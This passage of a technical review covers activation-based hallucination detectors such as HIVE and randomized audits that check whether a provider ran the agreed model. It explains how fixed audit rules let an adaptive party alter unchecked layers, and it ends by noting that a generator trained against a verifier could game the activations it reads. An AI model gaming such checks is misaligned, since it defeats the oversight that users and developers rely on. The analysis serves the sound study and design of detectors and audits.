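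To test whether the methods depended on position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object's mention, which moved the mention earlier in the caption. For comparison, they replaced those sentences with generic text, which removed the meaning but kept the mention in roughly the same position. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the fall in SVAR's scores and 98% of the fall in PAS's. For two methods that compare the activations for words and image regions, the figures were 67% and 20%.

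The shortcut fails when the model describes objects in a different order. When the researchers prompted LLaVA to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, it hallucinated objects earlier, and the performance of SVAR and PAS fell nearly to chance. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with a position-only baseline.

For HIVE, the equivalent would be a record of how many answer positions changed at each of the last eight steps. The verifier can partly infer this record from its input, because the changed-position vector is all zeros when nothing changed. Answers the model was still filling in at the end may be more likely to be wrong. If so, the record would contain a real signal that the text doesn't show, but a classifier could use it by reading eight numbers instead of 16 activations.

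### Benchmarks that give away the label

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets. Four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, put both the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. A baseline that measures only the similarity of the answer texts reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. An activation probe could score well on such data by detecting differences in wording. But the baseline compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer, so its high scores show that a shortcut exists but not that any particular probe uses it.

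The other two datasets contain freely generated answers that people or an automatic judge labelled afterwards, and the text baseline had an AUROC of about 0.50 on them. On HaluBench, two supervised probes still reached about 0.91. On RAGTruth, whose answers are supposed to follow a source text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. With only about 100 test answers for RAGTruth, the standard error is roughly 0.06, so the test could have missed a weak signal.

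These results are another reason to be cautious about Lee and colleagues' layer comparisons, which used HaluEval and TruthfulQA. Each prompt contained only one of the two answers, so a probe couldn't compare them, but it could still have learned how their wording typically differs.

HIVE is less exposed to clues in the wording because Dream and LLaDA write their own answers. Its text-only control can also read the wording, so any clues that control can learn don't explain HIVE's gain. The gain is also unlikely to come from a quirk of one question set. Zhao and colleagues trained HIVE on Dream's TriviaQA answers, and without further training it beat a text-only verifier trained the same way by 2.85 points on HotpotQA and 5.10 on NQOpenLike. But this test kept the trained selector and verifier together, so any code between them could have carried over to the new questions.

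### Controls with random labels

Another check is to shuffle the correctness labels among the answers and repeat the training and testing. The AUROC on new answers should then be about 50%. A clearly higher average would reveal a fault in the procedure, such as choosing the layer on the test data.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran tests of this kind with 30 shuffles each, and no method did significantly better than chance on RAGTruth. These tests are coarse, because the smallest possible p-value with 30 shuffles is 1/31, about 0.03. Zhao and colleagues report no random-label control for HIVE.

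A control task with shuffled labels can't detect encoding, because the selector can't predict a random label for a new answer and so has no prediction to encode in its choice of activations. Detecting encoding requires labels that are arbitrary but learnable. For example, a developer could flip a coin for each possible first word of an answer and use the result to label every answer that begins with that word. The activations identify the word, so the selector and probe could learn these labels and apply them to new answers.

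The developer would then try to predict the labels from the chosen pairs alone, using words that the coin had sorted into two groups. Because the groups are arbitrary, the best places to read should not differ between them. If the developer could still predict the labels, and repeated coin flips gave the same result, the selector must have learned in training to encode the labels in its choice of pairs.

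## Where the useful signal lies, and what selection maps can show

After showing that a verifier's gain comes from the selected activations, a developer can use two kinds of chart to find where in the generator those activations are. A layer profile gives the accuracy of a probe trained at each layer. A selection map gives the number of times a selector chose each layer-step pair. Selection maps are easier to misread because they record choices rather than accuracy.

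### Depth in left-to-right models

Lee and colleagues report the best single layer for every combination of model and dataset, with its AUROC.

| Model | Layers | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14 (0.937) | 12 (0.963) | 13 (0.951) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 16 (0.940) | 14 (0.960) | 14 (0.955) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 (0.943) | 18 (0.961) | 18 (0.957) |

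The best layer is 38–44% of the way up Llama, 44–50% of the way up Mistral and 64% of the way up Qwen. In these tests, the best depth depends more on the model than on the dataset. Under the halfway rule, the verifier reads layer 14 in Qwen, four layers below the best.

The peaks are also broad. The five layers LayerMix chose for Qwen on TruthfulQA were neighbours with similar scores, so the band they form is more informative than layer 18 alone. The small shifts between datasets in Llama and Mistral could easily be due to chance.

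Although the datasets shared a best layer, the directions that separate factual from hallucinated answers were nearly perpendicular from one dataset to the next. When Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves by question category, the directions for the two halves in Qwen had a cosine similarity of 0.855, compared with about 0.10 between datasets. They conclude that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. That may be right, but both halves of TruthfulQA also share a writing style, and a direction that tracks style would give the same result.

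Wang and colleagues also find that intermediate layers work best, this time on answers the models wrote themselves, and that the exact depth varies with the model and the dataset. They tested four possible explanations, each with one or more criteria for choosing a layer. Middle layers may be richer in meaning, contain features that suit the task, discard redundant detail, or have a higher capacity for information. None of the existing criteria reliably found good layers. FEPoID's better results give some support to the capacity explanation, but why middle layers work so well is still unsettled.

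Middle layers aren't best for every task. Li and Zhu found that upper layers generally worked best for checking mathematical solutions, and in the study of bias probes, the best layer was often at the very bottom of the model. "Middle layers" is a fair summary for factual answers from left-to-right models of around 8 billion parameters, but extending it to other tasks or models is a guess.

### Positions within the answer

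Reading at the end of the first sentence instead of the last token improved AUROC considerably for LLaMA. Wang and colleagues measured Fisher separation to look for the cause. This is the variance between right and wrong answers relative to the variance within each group. Reading at the earlier position raised it from 0.0013 to 0.0185 on TriviaQA and from 0.0016 to 0.0340 on PsiLoQA.

Even the largest of these values is small. The difference between right and wrong answers accounts for little of the variation in an activation, and a probe works because it can ignore the rest. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that on supplied answers, the direction between the two class averages accounted for less than 3% of the total variance.

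When Wang and colleagues moved the reading position, detection improved markedly while the intrinsic dimension at the selected layers hardly changed. Intrinsic dimension may therefore help to find a good layer, but it doesn't measure how much evidence about correctness that layer contains.

Zhao and colleagues tested HIVE's two kinds of activation, from the last position and from the changed positions, separately on Dream's TriviaQA answers.

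| Activations given to the verifier | AUROC | Gain over text alone |
|---|---|---|
| None (the text-only control) | 88.54% | – |
| Changed positions only | 89.93% | 1.4 |
| Last position only | 90.48% | 1.9 |
| Both | 92.36% | 3.8 |

The two gains add up to 3.3 points, half a point less than the gain from using both kinds of activation. That difference is not meaningful, because these are single training runs. But the two kinds probably do hold different evidence, since adding one to the other would otherwise have brought little.

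In long written reasoning, the evidence may depend on more than one position. For example, Liang and colleagues' classifier relied on the change in activations from the start of the reasoning to the end, which can only be measured by reading both.

### HIVE's selection map

Zhao and colleagues ran the trained selector on every test answer and plotted how often it chose each layer-step pair. They report that it mostly chose a sparse subset of steps and layers, which they take as a sign that some pairs are more informative than others.

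The selector makes 16 choices per answer, so the entries in such a map for Dream's 224 pairs add up to 16, and no entry can exceed 1. Random selection would make every entry about 0.07, while a selector that always chose the same 16 pairs would give 16 entries of 1 and 208 of 0. A highly concentrated map therefore means that the selector chooses nearly the same pairs for every answer. The more concentrated the map, the weaker the case for running a selector on each answer, since a fixed set of the most frequently chosen pairs would give the verifier almost the same input.

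The map covers only the last eight denoising steps, the only ones HIVE captures, so it can't show whether late steps are more informative than early ones. If tokens settle at an even rate, Dream has already fixed 28 of its 32 tokens before these steps begin, and LLaDA has fixed 24. In the example from Chang and colleagues, the provisional name changed between steps 40 and 43, which the map would not cover in a 64-step run.

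Zhao and colleagues also argue that useful evidence isn't confined to the final step, because restricting the choice to that step lowered AUROC by 3.2 points. The learned selector still chose the layers, but taking 16 pairs from one step meant reading 16 of Dream's 28 layers. If most of the evidence were in the top four layers, the selector would have had to include 12 worse ones, and the drop could come from those layers rather than from the missing steps. Repeating the comparison with a budget of four pairs would largely avoid this problem.

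### Late layers in HIVE's printed example

Zhao and colleagues print part of the selector's choice for one answer. Asked for the sister of Castor and Pollux who was the mother of Hermione, the model answers Leda instead of Helen. The two highest-ranked pairs are layer 27 at steps 2 and 3, and the lowest-ranked of the 16 is layer 24 at step 0. Dream's layers run from 0 to 27, so if this is a Dream answer, the top two pairs come from the last layer and the lowest-ranked from the fourth-last. In LLaDA, they would come from the fifth-last and eighth-last. The retained steps run from 0 to 7, but it isn't clear whether step 0 is the earliest or the latest.

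Three pairs drawn at random from Dream's grid would all come from the top four layers only about 0.3% of the time, so the preference for late layers in this answer is unlikely to be luck. But the example includes only 3 of the answer's 16 pairs, and it doesn't show whether the preference holds across thousands of answers.

If HIVE does favour late layers generally, the contrast with the layer profiles may come from how the two kinds of model generate text. At the last token of a finished answer, the top layers of a left-to-right model are predicting the next token, which is often just an end marker. A diffusion model recomputes every position at every step using the whole answer, so its top layers may still reflect how well the answer fits together.

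HIVE's late layers are less likely to capture the moment when the model chooses a doubtful token. HIVE finds changed positions by comparing the text that goes into successive steps. When "Sydney" appears as a change, the model has already chosen it in the previous step, so HIVE reads that position with "Sydney" filled in. Evidence that "Canberra" was a close alternative would have to survive into the next step for HIVE to read it.

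The task could matter more than the type of model. Li and Zhu's good results with upper layers came from left-to-right models, so a preference for them isn't unique to diffusion models.

The selector might also favour late layers simply because their activations are larger. In many language models, activations grow from layer to layer because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Unless the system rescales them, larger activations tend to produce more extreme scores, both high and low, and a top-16 rule selects the highest. The selector might therefore favour late layers before any training, and training could preserve this bias because layer-step pairs with low scores get very little gradient.

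A developer could separate these explanations by training a small probe at each of the 224 pairs and plotting its AUROC. The resulting AUROC map could be compared directly with the layer profiles for left-to-right models. If it peaked at middle layers while the selection map peaked at the top, the selector's preference would be a poor guide to where the evidence is easiest to read.

### How duplicates distort a map

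How often a selector chooses a place depends on the other places it could choose. Suppose layers 20 and 21 have identical activations, while layer 9 holds different evidence. Across 1,000 answers, layer 20 scores higher than layer 9 on 600 and lower on 400. The table shows how often different selectors choose each layer.

| Selector | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one, layer 21 not in the grid | 400 | 600 | – |
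| Budget of one, random choice between equals | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Budget of one, slight bias towards layer 20 | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Budget of two, each layer scored separately | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| Budget of two, no duplicates allowed | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The contents of layers 9 and 20 are the same throughout, yet the map can show layer 9 as the layer selected most often or as the one selected least often, by a factor of two. Layer 21 can also look useless on the map when it is exactly as good as layer 20.

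With a budget of one, the duplicates split the selections between them. With a budget of two and separate scoring, they are selected together, leaving no room for layer 9. HIVE scores each pair separately, so its map is more likely to exaggerate duplicated evidence than to hide it. A bright patch covering several neighbouring pairs could be one piece of evidence counted many times.

HIVE's grid may contain exact duplicates. Dream takes 64 steps to fill 32 tokens, so at least half of its steps fill none. The step after one of these starts from the same text, and a model that doesn't receive the step number will compute the same activations again. If this happens within the last eight steps, two columns of the map represent the same activations, except for the vector for changed positions. The two top-ranked pairs in the printed example, layer 27 at adjacent steps, could be duplicates of this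 kind.

The grid is also a choice. Running Dream for 128 steps would create more duplicates, and the last eight steps would cover a shorter stretch of the writing. The map would probably look different, even though the network's weights would be the same.

### Testing whether evidence is concentrated

Evidence is concentrated in a set of places $S$ if $S$ is enough for the verifier and the remaining places are not. Testing this requires two new verifiers, one that reads only $S$ and one with a new selector that can choose from every place outside $S$. If the evidence is concentrated in $S$, the first should score high and the second low. For Dream on TriviaQA, a high score would be close to full HIVE's 92.4% and a low score close to the text-only control's 88.5%.

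| Reading only $S$ | Reading anything except $S$ | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | the evidence is concentrated in $S$ |
| high | high | $S$ has the evidence, but so do other places |
| low | high | $S$ matters little, however often the selector chose it |
| low | low | the evidence depends on combining $S$ with other places |

Both verifiers need fresh training, because an unchanged verifier can fail on unfamiliar input. The developer should also remove whole groups of neighbouring layers. In the example with three layers, removing layer 20 alone does not reduce performance, because the verifier can use layer 21 instead. For HIVE, a sensible first test would be to remove layers 24 to 27 at all eight steps, or 32 pairs, and compare the result with removing 32 random pairs.

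Retraining the selector with new random seeds is a much quicker check. Zhao and colleagues trained each selector in 5 to 20 minutes, so training 20 would take less than seven hours. If the resulting maps agreed, the pattern would at least be a stable product of the data and method. If they disagreed while the probes' accuracy stayed the same, many places would be interchangeable, and no single map would deserve much attention.

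The developer should also plot the map of an untrained selector. Its step and layer embeddings are random but identical for every answer, so it may favour the same few pairs across the whole test set and produce a sparse map. Only the difference between the maps before and after training could reflect what the selector learned. Zhao and colleagues ran neither check.

### Neurons as a test case

Lee and colleagues ran part of this programme at the finer level of neurons, meaning the individual numbers in an activation vector. They trained a probe with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights. They then trained new probes on only the top-ranked neurons. The last column below gives the share of the full probe's advantage over chance that each smaller probe keeps.

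| Neurons read | AUROC | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|
| All (3,584 or 4,096) | 0.950 | 100% |
| 200 selected | 0.933 | 96% |
| 100 selected | 0.919 | 93% |
| 50 selected | 0.896 | 88% |
| 100 random | 0.840 | 76% |

Lee and colleagues highlight that 200 selected neurons keep 98.3% of the full AUROC, while 100 random ones reach only 0.840. The percentage makes the result look better than it is, because a score with no information already has an AUROC of 0.5. The comparison also changes both the number of neurons and how they are chosen. With 100 neurons each, the AUROC is 0.919 for selected neurons and 0.840 for random ones. Selection therefore accounts for 0.079 of the original 0.093 gap, and using 200 neurons instead of 100 accounts for the other 0.014.

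The more surprising result is how well random neurons do. Suppose the evidence were spread evenly over about 3,900 neurons with independent noise. The distance between the average scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations, would then grow with the square root of the number of neurons read. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 2.33. With 100 neurons, the distance would be

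$$2.33\times\sqrt{\frac{100}{3900}}\approx 0.37,$$

which gives an AUROC of only about 0.60. The real figure of 0.840 means that the neurons overlap heavily in what they show about the answer. A small set can be sufficient in such a vector without being special.

The selected neurons were not stable either. Lee and colleagues repeated the ranking in five cross-validation folds, and only 4 of the top 20 neurons appeared in all five lists, even though any two training sets shared three quarters of their data. This is typical of an L1 penalty, which tends to keep one of two neurons that contain nearly the same information and drop the other. Small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. Lee and colleagues reasonably conclude that the signal is spread out and that there is no fixed set of "hallucination neurons". They didn't test a probe on all the neurons except the top 200, but the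 result for random neurons suggests it would do well.

Removal tests can mislead too. Lee and colleagues removed a single direction from the activations, the one joining the average factual answer to the average hallucinated one, and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Its AUROC was 0.499. This looks like proof that all the evidence lies along one direction, but a linear probe could hardly have done otherwise. After the removal, both classes have the same average activation $\mu$ in the training data. The penalty function $\ell_y$ that logistic regression applies to answers of class $y$ is convex, so for any weights $w$ and constant $b$,

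$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_y(w\cdot h+b)\mid y\big]\ \ge\ \ell_y(w\cdot\mu+b).$$

The right-hand side is the penalty for giving every answer the same score. Since $\mu$ is now the same for both classes, no linear probe can beat a constant score on the training data, regardless of where the evidence was before. Reading only the removed direction gave an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for a well-regularized probe on the whole vector. The other directions help a great deal when combined with this one, probably by cancelling noise. Lee and colleagues call the removed direction necessary but insufficient.

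### Readable and used

A probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can read, but the model may not use that information to write its answer. A layer profile also doesn't show where the model computed the information. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so information layer 10 added may still be readable at layer 18, or even easier to read there.

Finding out what a model uses requires changing its activations and watching its behaviour. Lee and colleagues did this on a small scale with Qwen2.5-7B. They added different amounts of the direction between the two class averages to the activations at layer 18, then measured how often the model rated the true answer highest on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. The score changed steadily with the amount added, by a total of 0.058, or about 47 of the 817 questions. Ten random directions gave scores between 0.321 and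 0.342, and the lowest and highest scores from the class-average direction both fell outside that range.

Lee and colleagues also tried the direction of the full probe's weights, which had a weaker effect with no steady trend, and the scores stayed between 0.325 and 0.330. Yet for Qwen on TruthfulQA, the full probe had an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.815 for the direction between the averages. The full probe was therefore better at detecting hallucinated answers, but its direction was less effective at changing the model's behaviour. This is a pilot on one model and one dataset. Lee and colleagues also define the direction between the averages as pointing towards hallucinated answers but report that adding it made the model more truthful, so they presumably reversed the sign for this experiment.

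The number of neurons can differ in the same way. Lee and colleagues cite *H-Neurons* (Gao and colleagues, 2025), which reports from intervention experiments that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons drive hallucinations. That is compatible with a probe needing about 5% of the neurons in a layer to reach nearly full accuracy, since many neurons may reflect the activity of a few without having any influence themselves.

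HIVE's output could easily mislead readers because each verdict comes with a one-sentence explanation and a list of the selected pairs, which the verifier merely copies from its prompt. In the example about Leda, the verifier is trained to write that the answer is likely wrong "based on the provided hidden evidence" and to name "Leda (or Leta)" as the suspect phrase. That phrase presumably comes from the automatic judge, which read only text. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their human check of the labels doesn't establish that such explanations are faithful to the activations, or that the selected pairs are evidence a person could interpret.

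## Randomizing the choice when the inspected party can adapt

Random selection did worst in HIVE's ablation, but the models that Zhao and colleagues inspected could not respond to the choice of layers and steps. A company that sells access to a language model can respond, and because its customers see only the text, it could save money by running a cheaper version of the model they paid for. If it knows that a customer checks only certain layers, it can compute those honestly and use cheaper computations for the rest.

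The customer, or someone acting for them, is then an auditor rather than a verifier. An auditor checks whether the provider ran the agreed model, so a correct answer from a different model should fail.

### Committing before the draw

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, describe a way to audit some of a model's layers without rerunning the whole model.

1. The provider runs the model and computes a commitment from the activations at every layer. This is a 48-byte tag, which the provider publishes with the answer. It can't change an activation afterwards without contradicting the tag.
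2. The auditor draws some layers and, within each, some individual numbers to check.
3. For each of these, the provider reveals the number and the earlier activations from which the model computes it, with a proof that they match the tag.
4. The auditor, who has the model's weights, recomputes the number and rejects the answer if the difference exceeds a small tolerance. The tolerance allows for rounding differences between machines.

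On LLaMA2-13B, this added 0.97% to the provider's time and took the auditor 12 ms. But the tag alone doesn't prove that the provider ran the right model, because a provider can also commit to activations from a model that needs less compute. The auditor can detect that substitution only in the layers it draws and recomputes.

Suppose the provider has altered one layer, so that a share $\rho$ of its numbers are wrong by more than the tolerance. If the auditor draws that layer with probability $p$ and checks $k$ numbers in it, the chance of catching the alteration is at least

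$$p\,\big[1-(1-\rho)^k\big],$$

apart from a negligible chance that the provider breaks the cryptography. With $\rho=10\%$ and $k=20$, the bracket is 88%. Checking more numbers brings it closer to 100%, but that doesn't help if $p$ is zero.

The draw must come after the commitment, and the provider must have no influence over it. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) tests a similar system in which the commitment determines the draw. A provider can then keep preparing false records until the draw misses the false parts, and each attempt took only 12.5 ms on GPT-2. Lim and Yong therefore require a random value from the auditor or a public source, and allow only one accepted commitment per request. For audits of fine-tuning, *ReplayAudit* (2026) also takes its random draw from a public source after the provider has sealed its records.

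### The impact score and the budget

Baser and colleagues compute each layer's impact score from its weights. For a weight matrix $W$, they take the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. They then estimate how slowly the largest eigenvalues tail off. With $\Lambda_{(r)}$ for the $r$-th largest eigenvalue and $\chi$ for the number of large eigenvalues used, the estimate is

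$$\hat\alpha = 1+\frac{\chi}{\sum_{r=1}^{\chi}\ln\big(\Lambda_{(r)}/\Lambda_{(\chi+1)}\big)}.$$

If the four largest eigenvalues are 16, 8, 4 and 2 and $\chi=3$, the logarithms add up to 4.16 and $\hat\alpha$ is 1.72. If they are 4, 3, 2.5 and 2, $\hat\alpha$ is 3.27. A low value means that a few directions dominate, and Baser and colleagues report that altering such layers tends to change the output more. The impact score for layer $i$, which has $P_i$ parameters, is

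$$\nu_i=\frac{\hat\alpha_{\max}-\hat\alpha_i}{\hat\alpha_{\max}-\hat\alpha_{\min}}\cdot\frac{P_i}{\sum_j P_j}.$$

Several auditors can share the work. Each covers at most one unbroken run of layers, and no two auditors cover the same layer. The total workload of a run, measured for example by its number of parameters, must fit that auditor's budget. A short program finds the permitted allocation with the highest total score. The provider also has the weights, so it can compute the same allocation if it knows the budgets.

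Baser and colleagues therefore add a parameter $\gamma$. With probability $\gamma$ the auditors use the highest-scoring allocation, and otherwise they draw one at random from all the permitted allocations. If $c_\ell$ is the share of permitted allocations that include layer $\ell$, the auditors check that layer with probability

$$p_\ell=\begin{cases}\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,c_\ell & \text{if the highest-scoring allocation includes it,}\\(1-\gamma)\,c_\ell & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

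For any $\gamma$ below 1, every layer therefore has some chance of a check, provided that it fits at least one auditor's budget.

A uniform draw over allocations covers some layers more often than others. With one auditor, four layers of equal cost and a budget of two layers, there are eight permitted allocations: three neighbouring pairs, four single layers and the empty one. Each end layer appears in two of the eight and each middle layer in three, and the average draw covers only 1.25 layers. Drawing from the three pairs alone would raise every layer's chance, to 1/3 at the ends and 2/3 in the middle. Baser and colleagues' guarantee also holds for other distributions, so a designer could make this change.

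### Results for each choice

Baser and colleagues first tested impact-based selection on alterations made without regard to it. They added noise to a random half of the layers and kept the 1,000 cases per model in which the output changed. Selecting by impact score covered up to 75% more of the altered layers than selecting by other scores at the same budget.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar advantage for a score based on Fisher information, which measures how sharply a model's predictions respond to small changes in a layer's weights. With half of the layers audited, choosing by this score covered 9.6 percentage points more of the total sensitivity than choosing at random, averaged over three models. The random figures probably come from few draws, since a random half should cover about 50% on average, but random choice covered 79.3% in TinyLLaMA.

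Baser and colleagues then simulated a provider that knows $\gamma$, the scores and the budgets. The table gives percentages of all attempted alterations.

| $\gamma$ | 0 (random) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (impact-based) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected | 19.82% | 22.86% | 35.12% | 62.70% | 100% |
| Undetected and changed the output | 10.62% | 6.80% | 5.38% | 4.16% | 3.98% |

The predictable choice catches no alterations, the worst possible result on the first measure, because the provider alters only layers that the auditors never check. Random selection catches about four in five. The predictable choice does better than random selection on the second measure, because the layers outside the highest-scoring allocation rarely affect the output in this test.

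The right measure depends on what the auditor wants to prevent. A provider that bills for the full model while running a cheaper approximation has cheated even if the text stays the same, so the first measure fits that case. If the customer only cares about wrong outputs, the second is more relevant, but 3.98% isn't an upper bound. Baser and colleagues present these results as evidence about one family of attacks, and a provider that found an influential layer outside the fixed allocation could alter it without any risk of detection.

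The middle columns probably make mixing look somewhat better than it is. An alteration outside the highest-scoring allocation escapes detection whenever the auditors use that allocation, so at least 25%, 50% and 75% of such alterations should escape at the three middle values of $\gamma$. The reported figures are all lower, so the simulated provider must sometimes have altered layers inside the allocation. A provider that always altered the least-audited layers would have escaped detection more often.

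### The best mixture in a simple game

The reasoning behind random audits comes from physical security. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) point out in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* that attackers can exploit a predictable allocation of police or checkpoints, and they mention a randomized system in use at Los Angeles International Airport. In the usual model, the defender commits to a set of probabilities, and the attacker learns them and picks the best target.

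In a small game of this kind, the provider alters one layer and the auditor can check $K$ layers per answer. The loss is zero if the auditor checks the altered layer, and otherwise it equals that layer's impact, $v_i$. The auditor checks each layer $i$ with probability $c_i$, and these probabilities add up to $K$. The provider knows the probabilities and alters the layer with the largest expected loss, $v_i(1-c_i)$. The auditor therefore sets the probabilities to make that largest expected loss, $t$, as small as possible.

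Layers with impacts of $t$ or less need no audits. For the others, any probability that pushes the expected loss below $t$ uses up budget that would do more good elsewhere, so the best choice makes all their losses equal:

$$v_i(1-c_i)=t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c_i=1-\frac{t}{v_i}.$$

If the auditor spreads the checks over $n$ layers, the probabilities add up to $n-t\sum 1/v_i$. Setting this equal to $K$ gives

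$$t=\frac{n-K}{\sum_i 1/v_i}.$$

With impacts of 8, 4, 2 and 2 and $K=2$, the sum of $1/v_i$ is 1.375 and $t$ is $2/1.375$, or about 1.45. The probabilities are 9/11, 7/11, 3/11 and 3/11. No other probabilities do better, because getting the largest loss below 1.45 would require raising all four, and they already add up to 2.

The last column of the table shows the average loss if the provider doesn't adapt and alters one of the four layers at random.

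| Auditing rule | Probability of a check (impacts 8, 4, 2, 2) | Worst loss | Average loss, provider not adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 4 | 2 |
| Always the top two | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 2 | 1 |
| Top two 60% of the time, otherwise uniform | 80%, 80%, 20%, 20% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Best mixture | 82%, 64%, 27%, 27% | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Always auditing the top two is best against a provider that doesn't adapt, and uniform auditing is worst, but the best mixture beats both when the provider adapts. The third row uses the same kind of mixture as TensorCommitments, with $\gamma=0.6$, and gets most of the benefit with a single parameter.

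Uniform auditing still does worse than always auditing the top two here, because one layer has a much larger impact than the rest. If the impacts were 8, 7, 6 and 5, the worst loss would be 6 when always auditing the top two, but only 4 with uniform auditing. Uniform auditing is the best mixture when all the impacts are equal. This is effectively the case for an auditor who counts every undetected alteration as equally bad, as in the first row of Baser and colleagues' results.

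The auditor's best strategy may also leave some layers unchecked. With $K=1$, applying the formula to all four layers gives $t=2.18$ and negative probabilities for the layers with an impact of 2. Dropping those layers gives $t=2.67$, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 for the first two layers.

### What the game leaves out

In the game, the auditor can check any two layers together, but an auditor in TensorCommitments has to cover neighbouring ones. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) treats a defender's probabilities as a weighted average of permitted assignments, so the auditor can use only probabilities that come from mixing permitted sets of layers. If the four layers come in the order 8, 4, 2, 2 and a single auditor covers two neighbours, the best plan is to check the first pair 80% of the time and the last pair 20%. The worst loss is then 1.6, up from 1.45 when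 the auditor can check any two layers.

The game also assumes that every layer takes the same amount of work to check and that a check always catches an alteration. In the real scheme, some layers take more work than others, and a check can miss errors that affect few numbers or stay within the tolerance. A provider can also alter several layers at once, which can do more damage but gives the auditor more chances to catch an alteration.

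Unlike the exact impacts in the game, Baser and colleagues' scores are estimates. Their formula gives the layer with the highest $\hat\alpha$ a score of zero, so the best mixture for those scores would never check it. If that layer mattered more than its score suggests, a provider could exploit the error. Keeping some uniform auditing guards against this.

Finally, the game covers one answer and has no penalty for getting caught. A provider that cheats regularly faces many audits, and a fine or a lost contract may deter it even if each audit has a small chance of success. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a system that picks requests to audit at random. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit exposes 1% of the cheating it examines, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of at least one detection is

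$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.1\times0.01)}\approx 3{,}000.$$

This number doesn't depend on how many requests the provider handles in total, so a large service could spread the cost very thinly.

### When to randomize

These arguments apply when the inspected party knows or can work out the selection rule and can adapt to it. Wang recommends impact-based selection only if the auditor keeps the rule secret or accepts probabilistic detection. A fixed set of layers is hard to keep secret because the provider has to answer each challenge and so learns which layers the auditor checks. If the auditor draws new layers at random after every commitment, the provider can learn at most the selection probabilities from past challenges.

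An auditor may not need to know whether the provider knows the probabilities. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* notes that in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, the defender's best probabilities are the same whether the attacker observes them first or both sides choose at once. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) extends this result to a wider class of security games, but finds that it can fail when the attacker can attack several targets.

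For a verifier like HIVE's, the generator's weights are already fixed when the selector is trained, so random selection loses useful evidence and gains nothing. Random selection could become useful if a developer later trained the generator to score well with the verifier. That training might change the activations at the layers and steps the verifier reads without improving the answers, and a fixed selection would be the easiest to exploit.
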